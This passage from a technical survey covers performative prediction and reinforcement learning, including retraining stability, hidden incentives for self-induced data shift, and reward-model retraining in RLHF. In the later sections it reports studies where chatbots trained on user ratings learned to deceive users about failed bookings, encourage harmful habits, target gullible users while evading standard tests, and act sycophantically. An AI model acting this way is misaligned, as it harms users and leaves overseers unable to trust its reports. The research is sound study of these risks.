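Steering also affects what a developer can learn later. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model trained on a sample of people who react to its predictions will work for everyone else. Their upper bound on the model's excess error grows with the share of the sample that reacts. With more data, the bound approaches zero only if that share does too. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions and the rest of the population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate until the developer releases it widely.

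They illustrate this with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and the training may make the prediction false. Within 14 days, 1,816 people, or 3 per cent, had changed in at least one recorded feature. This gave a bound of 0.30, measured in logistic loss, on the gap between the model's error in the whole population and its error on the sample. About 0.29 of the bound came from the people who changed and 0.01 from the limited size of the sample.

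A gap of 0.30 is large, given that a forecast of 50 per cent for everyone has a loss of 0.69. But it is a worst-case limit, and the actual gap may be far smaller. The records also don't include past predictions, so the 3 per cent may have changed for other reasons. Rodemann and colleagues advise using the model trained before anyone reacted, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people react.

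### When steering is the point

The case for the optimum is strongest when the loss measures something people want to reduce. If a navigation app's loss is average journey time, or a health agency's is the number of infections, the purpose of the forecast is to change behaviour. An app that only fitted its forecasts to existing traffic would miss the chance to spread drivers over more roads.

Miller and colleagues suggest adding such a goal to an ordinary loss, for instance by penalizing a bank's model for causing defaults. They point out that this penalty does not affect retraining, because it depends only on the data, which retraining treats as fixed when choosing the next model. The penalty has an effect only if the developer optimizes performative risk.

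Suppose, for example, that a bank makes the same forecast q for all applicants, and that the default rate is 0.3 + 0.25q because a higher forecast means a higher interest rate. Retraining settles at a forecast of 40 per cent, which matches the actual default rate. If the bank adds the default rate itself to its squared error, retraining still gives 40 per cent, but the optimal forecast drops to 10 per cent and the default rate to 32.5 per cent. Fewer people default, but the forecast is 22.5 percentage points too low. It now serves to set interest rates, and would mislead anybody who took it as an estimate of risk.

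The case against the optimum is strongest when the loss is prediction error and the data describe people, because a platform then gains whenever its users become more predictable, whether or not that is good for them. Even with a sensible loss, the result also depends on how the developer models people's reactions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a finding that the common assumption of perfectly rational applicants leads to the optimal rule with the highest social burden, compared with a broad class of other assumptions. Social burden is the cost that qualified applicants have to bear to be accepted.

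## What changes when the learner is a policy that acts over time?

A policy that acts over time affects its own data even if no one reacts to it, because each action helps determine the next situation, whereas a predictor's data change only if people or institutions react to it. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

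Ordinarily the rewards r and transition probabilities P do not depend on the policy. A chess program that changes its openings reaches different positions, but the rules of chess stay the same. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic let both depend on the deployed policy in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2023, first version 2022). Deploying a policy π produces an environment M(π) with rewards r_π and transition probabilities P_π. Their examples are recommender systems, which change who uses a platform and how, and self-driving cars, which change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

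*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) distinguishes performativity from a policy's ordinary influence on its data. Any policy affects which data it encounters, but a performative one also changes the process that generates them. For a language model, where the state is the conversation so far, response shift can happen while the reward function r and the transition probabilities P stay the same, whereas preference shift is a change in r itself.

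### Stable and optimal policies

Let V(π, π′) be the value of policy π′ in the environment that deploying π causes. The performative value of π is V(π, π). A policy π_S is performatively stable if V(π_S, π_S) ≥ V(π_S, π′) for every policy π′. A policy is performatively optimal if it has the highest performative value. These are the earlier definitions with value in place of loss.

Mandal and colleagues show the difference with a single state and two actions. If the policy chooses action a with probability θ, then a pays 1/2 − εθ and b pays 1/2 + εθ. Whenever θ is above zero, b pays more, so the best reply is to play only b. At θ = 0 both actions pay 1/2 and no other policy would do better, so always playing b is the only stable policy. It earns 1/2 per step. In general the policy earns

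θ(1/2 − εθ) + (1 − θ)(1/2 + εθ) = 1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ),

which is highest at θ = 1/4, where it equals 1/2 + ε/8.

With ε = 0.2, the optimal policy gets an average reward of 0.525 per step. It chooses a, which gives a reward of 0.45, a quarter of the time because this keeps the reward for b at 0.55. A learner retrained on data from this policy would always choose b, expecting a reward of 0.55, but would then get 0.5.

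### Why the supervised proof fails

The supervised convergence theorem relies on comparing best fits, which must be unique and change smoothly with the data. Optimal policies may not meet these conditions. Suppose a corridor forks. One policy turns left and acts well there but would act badly on the right, and another does the reverse. Both may be optimal, but their average goes each way half the time and makes mistakes on both sides.

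Mandal and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its occupancy measure d, where d(s, a) is the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. With γ = 0.9 the entries add up to 10. The value is then simply the sum of d(s, a)·r(s, a), and averages of optimal solutions are optimal. A list of numbers is a possible occupancy measure if, for each state s,

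Σ_a d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} d(s′, a) P(s | s′, a),

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. In words, visits to a state must equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that a stable occupancy measure exists, provided that the sensitivity of rewards and transitions to d has a limit.

Retraining may not converge to a stable policy even if one exists, so the learner subtracts a quadratic penalty, (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)², from its objective. This makes the best d unique. But P appears in the constraints, so the set of possible occupancy measures changes whenever the environment reacts. A bank always chooses its next model from the same set, whereas here a d that was possible last month may be impossible now because users move between states differently.

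The dual problem gets around this. It assigns each state a Lagrange multiplier, which weights any mismatch between visits and arrivals. The multipliers can be any real numbers, whatever P is, so the set to search no longer depends on P, which enters only the formula to be minimized. Mandal and colleagues prove that with a large enough λ, retraining is a contraction in these multipliers, and the quadratic penalty lets them translate the result back into occupancy measures.

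### How large the penalty has to be

Let ε_r and ε_p be the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions, and S the number of states. Retraining converges to a stable point of the penalized problem if

λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

With 10 states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and fixed transitions, λ must be above about 76,000. If the transitions also change with the policy, with ε_p = 0.01, λ must be above about 2 million.

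A penalty coefficient of 76,000 makes the original rewards almost irrelevant. Suppose there are two actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that the total reward is at most 10. The penalty is then at least 190,000 for every policy. Removing the rewards altogether would move the best occupancy measure, whose entries add up to 10, by a distance of at most 0.00006. The policy spreads its visits over states and actions as evenly as the transitions allow, and it is stable mainly because it hardly responds to rewards.

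The condition is also far stricter than necessary for this example. With fixed transitions, the penalized problem is to find the possible occupancy measure closest to r/λ. Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart, so retraining is a contraction whenever λ is above ε_r, which is 0.01. The general threshold is 76,000 because its proof also has to cover transitions that change.

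In the one-state example with ε = 0.2, γ = 0.9 and penalty weight λ, each round of retraining replaces θ with 1/2 − 0.02θ/λ, or with 0 if that value is negative.

| λ | Retraining from θ = 0 | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | alternates between 0 and 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.04 | settles at 0.333 | 0.522 |
| 1 | settles at 0.490 | 0.502 |
| 4,800 (the theorem's threshold) | settles just below 0.5 | 0.500 |

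A moderate penalty does better here than the unpenalized stable policy, but only because it happens to push θ toward the optimum. With the penalty at the theorem's threshold, the policy chooses actions almost uniformly at random.

Mandal and colleagues also bound how far the penalized solution can fall short of exact stability under the original rewards. With a suitable λ, the shortfall is at most a constant times S^{3/2}(ε_r + Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁶. In the ten-state example, this limit is 316,000 times the constant, while no policy can earn more than 10, so the bound is informative there only if the constant is very small. It still implies that the shortfall goes to zero as the environment's reaction goes to zero.

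### Retraining in a grid world

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation where several agents steer one actor across a grid to a goal. The learner, called the principal, proposes a direction at each step, and the other agents, called followers, can override it by majority. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01 on most cells, 0.02 on some and 0.5 on dangerous ones, and a follower that intervenes receives a further penalty of 0.05. The followers adjust to each new policy the principal adopts, so the principal's environment changes with its policy. Each follower also has a slightly altered map of the grid, so its preferred direction can differ from the principal's.

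A parameter β sets how sharply the followers react. If one choice is better than another by 0.1, they choose it with odds of about 2.7 to 1 when β = 10, and about 485 million to 1 when β = 200. With the penalty λ set to 1, retraining failed to converge at β = 200 but converged when the followers reacted less sharply. With β fixed at 10, it converged only if λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ increased. A penalty of 1 would meet the theorem's condition only if the followers hardly reacted at all, so retraining again converges well outside the guaranteed range.

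The principal could also take one gradient step per round instead of solving the whole problem. This method converged for step sizes up to about 1/λ, fastest near that value, and diverged for much larger steps.

In these runs the principal knew exactly how the followers had reacted. A real learner gets data only from running its current policy, so it learns nothing about states it never visits. The guarantee for limited data therefore requires overlap, meaning that the best next policy takes any given action in any given state at most B times as often as the deployed policy did. In the simulation, recording more runs brought retraining closer to the stable policy, but with a fixed number of runs per round, the learned policy kept moving around in a small neighbourhood.

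### Slow reactions, many states and bad data

Users of a recommender or a chatbot usually adapt gradually. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends the work on populations with a memory to policies. In its model, the next environment depends on both the deployed policy and the previous environment.

Here too, the learner can wait several rounds before each retraining. Rank and colleagues prove that waiting allows a smaller penalty if the environment reacts only weakly to the policy in any one round. Using only the last round's data wastes the rest, so their own method uses data from every round since the last retraining, with more weight on recent rounds. With three rounds and weights that grow by 10 per cent each time, the last round supplies 37 per cent of the data, so each deployment has to supply far less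 than if only the last round were used. In a grid world with slowly adapting followers, this method converged faster than retraining every round, although it retrained only every third round.

If the transitions react to the policy, the required λ grows like S^{5/2}, where S is the number of states, so going from 10 states to 1,000 multiplies it by about 100,000. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) describes each state-action pair by D features and assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in them. Its condition on λ depends on D and not on S, but the transitions' sensitivity must now stay below a fixed limit, no matter how large λ is.

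The proof also assumes that any two possible occupancy measures differ in their total features by some minimum proportion. Policies can vary in S(A − 1) independent ways, where A is the number of actions, so if every state is reachable, at least that many features are needed to tell them all apart. With two actions, the theorem therefore needs at least as many features as states, even though the number of states no longer appears in its formula.

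Pollatos and colleagues allow an adversary to corrupt a fraction of the training data, for example with fake accounts on a platform or messages meant to poison a chatbot. Their version of retraining replaces ordinary averages with estimates that are less sensitive to extreme values. The upper limit on its final distance from the stable policy grows with the square root of the corrupted fraction, so four times as much corruption doubles that limit. The guarantee requires the deployed policy to take every action in every state with some minimum frequency.

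### Several learners, and reactions without a limit

An AI assistant may change its users' preferences while competing assistants adapt to the same users. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* to introduce a setting with several learners. They define a performatively stable equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing its policy if the environment stayed as it is. In potential games, where a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its own policy, they show that such an equilibrium exists if the environment's sensitivity to the agents' policies is bounded. Even if an agent took the environment's reaction into account, it could gain only a little by deviating from the equilibrium, and this gain shrinks to zero as the reaction does.

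All these results assume a limit on how strongly the environment reacts. Farina and Perdomo showed that predictors don't need this limit if the model is chosen at random from several. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this works only partly for policies. Some mixture of policies always comes as close as desired to local stability, meaning that no small change would raise its value in the environments it causes. But in some environments, for every mixture there is a very different policy that would do much better.

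His counterexample is a chain of stages, each with one safe action and one that ends the run with probability 2ε. The same action is safe at every stage, and which one it is depends on the deployed policy and is set to give that policy the worse outcome. With ten stages and ε = 0.25, a mixture of two policies that choose almost evenly, one leaning slightly towards each action, is almost exactly locally stable. Each action is safe half the time under this mixture, so a small shift towards one action helps as often as it hurts. The mixture survives all ten stages with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. A policy that always took the first action would survive about 50 per cent of the time, because it would be certain to survive whenever that action was safe.

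If the learner deployed that policy, the environment would make its action the dangerous one, and the policy would survive only one run in a thousand. Stability does not depend on this, because it is defined by comparing policies in the environments that the mixture causes. With a single stage, the difference between small and large changes disappears because survival is linear in the probability of each action. Over several stages the probabilities multiply, so choosing the same action consistently improves survival.

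Mandal recovers approximate global stability if every transition probability stays close to a fixed reference, even if it changes abruptly within that range. Rewards may react in any way. If transitions can differ from the reference by a total of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the gap is still only guaranteed to be at most 9, out of a maximum value of 10.

### Aiming at the optimal policy

Finding the performatively optimal policy resembles solving a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and followers respond. Mandal and colleagues note that computing the leader's best policy is NP-hard in games that unfold over several states, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. Performative reinforcement learning is more general in that it does not assume that the followers are rational, or even that there are followers. However, its sensitivity condition excludes some games, because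 followers who always choose their best reply can switch abruptly after a tiny change in the leader's policy. The simulated followers in the grid world react smoothly to avoid this problem.

The optimum can be reached under such smoothness conditions. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, use a black-box search like the one for predictors. They estimate the slope of the performative value by deploying pairs of policies altered slightly in opposite random directions. They also add a bonus for randomness to the objective, and prove that if the bonus's weight is large enough compared with the environment's reaction, any policy where the slope is zero is optimal for that objective. The number of policies to evaluate grows like 1/δ⁴, where δ is the remaining error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many evaluations.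 Each evaluation requires another deployment, and the environment has to finish reacting before the measurement.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) instead breaks the slope into parts. An ordinary policy gradient makes actions more likely if they do better than average. The performative version adds two terms, one for the policy's effect on the rewards and one for its effect on the transitions. In the one-state example, raising θ has an ordinary effect of −2εθ, because a has a lower reward than b. Raising θ also changes the rewards of both actions, which adds ε(1 − 2θ). The sum is ε(1 − 4θ), which is zero at θ = 1/4. Without the extra term, the learner would keep lowering θ until it reached the stable policy.

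In a grid-world comparison over 1,000 rounds, Basu and colleagues' method reached an average return of about 18, while ordinary penalized retraining stayed near 0. The retrained policy had almost stopped changing, while the better policy was still changing noticeably from round to round. The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment. Even in the special family of environments that the paper analyses most closely, the theorem allows a remaining error of R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward per step. Values range from −R/(1 − γ) to R/(1 − γ), so the permitted error is half the range. The method also needs to know or estimate how rewards and transitions depend on the policy, the same difficulty that performative gradient descent faces for predictors.

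### Could the reaction go into the state?

One objection is that none of this needs a new framework. If a recommender changes its users' tastes, the designer could include those tastes in the state. The rewards and transitions would then follow fixed rules again, and ordinary reinforcement learning would apply.

Sometimes a policy's effect on the population can be modeled exactly by including it in the state. In an example from Basu and colleagues, a bank's approval rate gradually changes the population's average credit score. Next month's average depends on this month's average and approval rate, so the bank could treat the average as the state and the approval rate as the action.

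The one-state example can also be described as an ordinary environment with a hidden state, rather than one that reacts to the policy. Suppose a is a dull video, b is an exciting one, and the state is the last video a person watched. After an exciting video, both give a reward of 1/2. After a dull one, a gives 1/2 − ε and b gives 1/2 + ε. If a policy ignores the state and shows dull videos with probability θ, the average reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b, exactly as before.

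This translation works if people react to what the policy has done to them, but not if they react to the policy itself. For example, applicants who read a bank's published rule may change their behaviour before the bank makes any decisions under it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which people, institutions and other algorithms observe a deployed system's behaviour and adapt. The state would then have to include what they have inferred about the system.

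The choice of a policy can always be treated as an action in a larger decision process. If the environment reacts fully each round and has no memory, this process is a bandit problem with one unknown payoff per policy. If the environment reacts gradually, as in the framework of Rank and colleagues, the state of the larger process is the whole current environment. Describing an environment with only 10 states and two actions takes 180 independent transition probabilities and 20 rewards. A firm that replaces its policy once a month would collect only twelve steps of experience with the larger process in a year.

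Including tastes in the state creates other problems. A platform observes clicks rather than tastes, so it has to infer the state from behaviour. The learner also has to plan much further ahead. With γ = 0.9, a reward 500 steps away has almost no weight, and giving it half the weight of an immediate reward requires γ to be about 0.9986. That lengthens the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), from 10 steps to about 720, and the amount of data the guarantees require grows with high powers of this horizon. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that many deployed systems work in environments too complex for them to represent fully, so that some of the change will always look like a shift in the rules.

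The larger state also changes which policy is best. In the video example, a learner that sees the last video and values future rewards will alternate between dull and exciting videos, because a dull video makes the next exciting one more welcome. With ε = 0.2, it earns an average of 0.6 per step. The best policy that ignores the state earns 0.525, and retraining without the state leads to 0.5. The gain comes entirely from managing the viewer's condition. A traffic controller should plan this way, because its job is to move cars to where they cause less delay. But if the state contains people's tastes, a learner that plans this way can earn more reward by changing those tastes.

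## Does retraining reward a learner for shifting its own data?

Ordinary retraining treats the latest data as fixed in each round, so it does not reward a model for its effect on the next batch. The data can still shift as a result of retraining. In the coin example with s = 0.2 and b = 0.25, retraining raises the default rate among applicants with patchy records from 70 to 76.7 per cent, although no round rewarded a model for raising it.

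That shift is a side effect. Training selects for a shift only if some models score better because they cause it. In the earlier coin example with s = 0 and b = 0.75, θ = 0.4 has a lower performative risk than the stable model, θ = 0, because of its effect on applicants. But a bank that starts at 0.4 and retrains moves to 0.3, then 0.225, and eventually to 0, losing the whole gain.

Suppose the bank stops retraining and instead gives each branch a slightly different model. Every year it copies the model with the lowest loss to all the other branches and makes small random changes to the copies. Each model's loss is now measured on applicants who have reacted to that model, so it equals 0.25 − 0.5θ², and the bank copies the model whose θ is furthest from zero. Forecasts drift away from 50 per cent until the payment record, which at first did not predict default, predicts it very well. The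 loss function is the same as before, and this can happen without anyone at the bank intending it.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for self-induced distribution shift. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score, and hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. In the bank's case, the incentive to make extreme forecasts was present all along, but retraining kept it hidden until copying the best branch's model revealed it.

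"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" describes two tests simple enough that a learner should exploit the incentive to shift its own data once training reveals it. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0, and its loss is the squared error. The intended answer is to predict 0 for both. But if the second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 raises the current loss by about 0.25 on average and, if the first number normally has a variance of 1, lowers the next step's loss by 1 on average. Ordinary gradient descent, which lowers only the current loss, learned to predict 0 for both.

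The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, compared with −1/2 for one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. Ordinary training produced almost no cooperation.

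They then added population-based training as an outer loop, a second learning process that adjusts the first. It runs many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With this outer loop, learners often failed both tests, even though the measure of performance had not changed. Failures were especially common when the population was large (up to 1,000 learners) and the interval was short.

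Krueger and colleagues proposed two explanations, and control experiments supported both. An outer loop can select for results over a longer period than the inner one. It can also pick up a correlation between cooperation and current reward, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, which raises its reward now. This correlation can affect learning even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. So setting a learner to ignore future rewards does not guarantee that it will behave as if it ignores them.

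Their larger simulation models a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which type of article a visitor will click, and the site uses the predictions to choose the top article. Seeing a type of article at the top increases a user's interest in it, and users who like the top article become more likely to return. The recommender can therefore change both what users click and which users visit. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders at a time, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps, and repeated this comparison 20 times with matching random seeds.

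The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users change faster, and users' interests change faster and further. For the same accuracy, it produced more change when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less when accuracy was low. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly good recommenders can exploit the incentive. They built the shift into the simulation, so the result is evidence that selection can enlarge a shift, but not that shifts on real news sites are this large.

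Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner to arrive, so a learner that cooperates gains no advantage over its rivals. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and an interval of one step, up to 20 per cent of moves were still cooperative. In the news simulation, swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift. The users in different copies came to differ, so a recommender that suited one copy might not suit the next.

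### How far ahead the score looks

The most direct way to create the incentive is to lengthen the horizon, the number of future steps whose reward counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a recommender can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values the first conspiracy video at −100, but it changes his tastes, and he values each later one at 100. Showing him these videos yields a total reward of −100 over one step and 0 over two. Over three or more steps, it is the best policy.

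Carroll and colleagues proved a general version for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot go back after changing from one to the other. If the recommender can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without the change, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough.

A short horizon is not always safer. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users trust the site less, so a recommender that counts only the next click will always choose it, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it. In this case, training rewards the click, and the loss of trust is a side effect. A short horizon can also reward influence itself, if the influence takes effect before the person gives a rating. People usually judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, so flattery or false confidence can raise that answer's score.

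Some developers lengthen the horizon by counting a user's later sessions. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, did this for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. They trained a model to predict 39 signals of user behaviour, including whether the user comes back within a few days, then trained the chatbot to raise a weighted sum of 26 of them. In a three-week trial with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who returned was 2.15 percentage points higher than with the existing chatbot after one day and 2.60 points higher after seven days.

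In simulated conversations, rewarding only the user's return raised predicted retention by only 0.78 points, compared with 1.54 for the weighted sum, because the predictions of return barely differed between possible replies. Rewarding only the user's agreement raised it by 1.47 points, while users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. A reward for what happens within a conversation can therefore have much the same effect as a reward for later sessions.

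This makes it hard to tell from a reward how far ahead training optimises. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the reward for a response is the predicted chance that the user will give it a "love" reaction. The researchers chose this signal because it correlates with long-term retention, so training may favour whatever brings users back, even though it optimises only one response at a time. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) similarly describes screening possible rewards for a recommender by how well they predict later engagement.

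Users may return because a product helps them or because using it has changed what they want, and a retention metric counts both. Zhu and colleagues argue that people have to return to Ash before it can help them, and they also gave weight to signs of therapeutic progress. Without such checks, a metric could favour something other than progress. In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. This is only a correlation, but if the chatbot's own messages cause part of it, a reward for long conversations would train chatbots to express romantic interest.

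### Choosing which version to release

Developers can also keep training short-sighted but select for long-run effects when they choose which version to release. In April 2025 OpenAI tested several versions of GPT-4o on some of its users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred one version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought this version was too eager to validate users. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) also attributes the problem to the training, which had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

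Such a trial resembles one round of population-based training. Each version is scored on users who have been talking to it, so any change it has caused in them counts towards its score. The April version's users may have liked flattery from the start, so the trial doesn't show that this version changed anyone's tastes. But if a company selects this way for every release, versions that make users more attached to them have an advantage. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and describes this as a sign that the product is useful. Moving users between versions every day would be equivalent to context swapping, but the company could then hardly tell which version had brought a user back.

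A developer who minimizes performative risk directly needs no outer loop to create the incentive, because that objective already counts people's reactions.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round they trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated version. The simulated users judged the chatbot the same way in every round.

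In a therapy setting, users wanted to give in to habits such as drug use and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them. In a booking setting, the booking tool failed and users could not see the error. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and to claim that bookings had gone through. In an advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks so that more users would try it.

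The advice setting comes closest to selecting for a shift, because the chatbot gets better ratings there by changing what the user does. In the therapy setting, it only learns to give users what they already wanted. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, since trying something harmful always turns out well there.

They then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users giving good ratings for harmful encouragement. These users' background information hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. It did not differ from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

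The safeguards they tried only partly worked. Mixing in safety-training data improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75 per cent of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings than others. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

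Most of these conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no clear increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that long horizons are safe.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users gave good ratings for harmful replies. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited these users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In the advice setting and a political setting where users liked to hear their own views, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

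The therapy prompts cast the model as a therapist and described the user as vulnerable, and larger models responded to these cues more cautiously. In the other two settings, the model had to infer from a user's writing style what the user would reward, and larger models did this better. The caution came from safety training and not from size alone, since two models with about 7 billion parameters but no safety training exploited users in the therapy setting about as much as the smallest chat models did.

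The training method probably mattered too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, so training could strengthen only replies that the model already gave fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best of 160 conversations, so a single unusual and harmful reply could enter the training data. The later results suggest that exploitation is not inevitable when users give bad feedback, but they come from small models and simulated users.

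### Is a short horizon enough?

If a developer trained only on immediate reward and never used long-run metrics to choose a reward or a model version, much of the incentive to shift the data would be gone, but the data would still shift. Krueger and colleagues likewise note that hiding the incentive to change people's preferences does not create an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer not to create one, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

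Suppose, for example, that 52 per cent of a site's viewers prefer dramas to documentaries, and the site shows everyone whichever is more popular. Each month, a tenth of the viewers who prefer the other genre switch to preferring the one they are shown. After ten months, 83 per cent prefer dramas. If only 48 per cent had preferred dramas at the start, a four-point difference that could be a sampling error, 83 per cent would have ended up preferring documentaries. Every decision maximized the next month's clicks, and nobody aimed at either result.

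A learner with a long horizon would instead move viewers towards whichever taste brings more clicks in the long run. That is worse than leaving the result to chance if clicks are a poor measure of what is good for people, but it could be better if the learner were trained on a better measure.

A developer who wants to limit the drift has to make that part of the objective. Carroll and colleagues considered a strict version, in which people's preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the best policy that met this condition was to do nothing.

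## What happens when a reward model is retrained on its own policy's outputs?

Even if reading a language model's writing never changes people's preferences, the model can still affect its own training data, because developers who retrain a reward model often collect the new comparisons on responses from the current policy. In that case, the model affects the data only through response shift, a change in which responses people compare.

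Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, map this procedure onto performative prediction. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually refers to training a policy against a reward model. The reward model corresponds to θ. The developer trains a policy to score well under θ, the policy writes pairs of responses, and people compare them. Those comparisons are the data distribution D(θ), and fitting the next reward model to them is one round of repeated risk minimization.

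A reward model is performatively stable if refitting it to comparisons of responses from a policy optimized against it leaves it unchanged. Performative optimality is a stranger goal, because a reward model could achieve low loss by causing the policy to write responses that are easy to compare.

### When response shift does no harm

If preferences stay fixed, response shift may leave the reward model unchanged. In the earlier example, where 75 people in 100 prefer response A to response B, only 18 per cent of the trained policy's pairs contain both an A and a B. People still pick A in three quarters of those pairs, so refitting gives the same reward gap of 1.1.

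This requires enough pairs that contain both an A and a B. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the gap is about 0.10 if half of them contain both, and 0.17 if 18 per cent do. If the policy wrote A 99.9 per cent of the time, only about two pairs in 1,000 would contain both, and the developer could hardly estimate the gap.

The reward model must also be able to represent what people want. Suppose x measures how detailed a response is, and the base model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. People's true reward is 2x − x², so they prefer more detail up to x = 1 and less beyond it. The reward model is limited to a straight line, wx. The best policy under this reward model has mean w/τ and the same variance as the base model. If the developer fits the line by least squares to reward differences between pairs of responses from a policy with mean c, its slope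 is 2 − 2c. Each round therefore replaces w with 2 − (2/τ)w, which is the retraining rule from the coin example with a signal of 2 and self-defeating feedback of −2/τ.

| τ | Comparisons used | Slopes of successive reward models | Policy's centre | Best centre for the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | latest round | 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 | settles at 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | latest round | 2, −2, 6, −10 | diverges | 0.667 |
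| 1 | all rounds | 2, 0, 0.667, 0.667 | settles at 0.667 | 0.667 |

With τ = 1, the first reward model rewards detail, and the policy overshoots to 2. People prefer less detail than that, so the next reward model moves the policy to −2. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds averages the reward models' slopes and stops the policy from swinging back and forth.

A stable reward model can still be badly wrong about responses that its policy doesn't write. With τ = 4, the stable slope is 1.333, so a response with x = 3 scores 4, while its true reward is −3. The model is therefore reliable only at the optimization strength used in retraining. If the developer kept it and lowered τ to 0.4, the policy would move to x = 3.3, where the model's scores are also badly wrong.

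### Four rounds with a simulated judge

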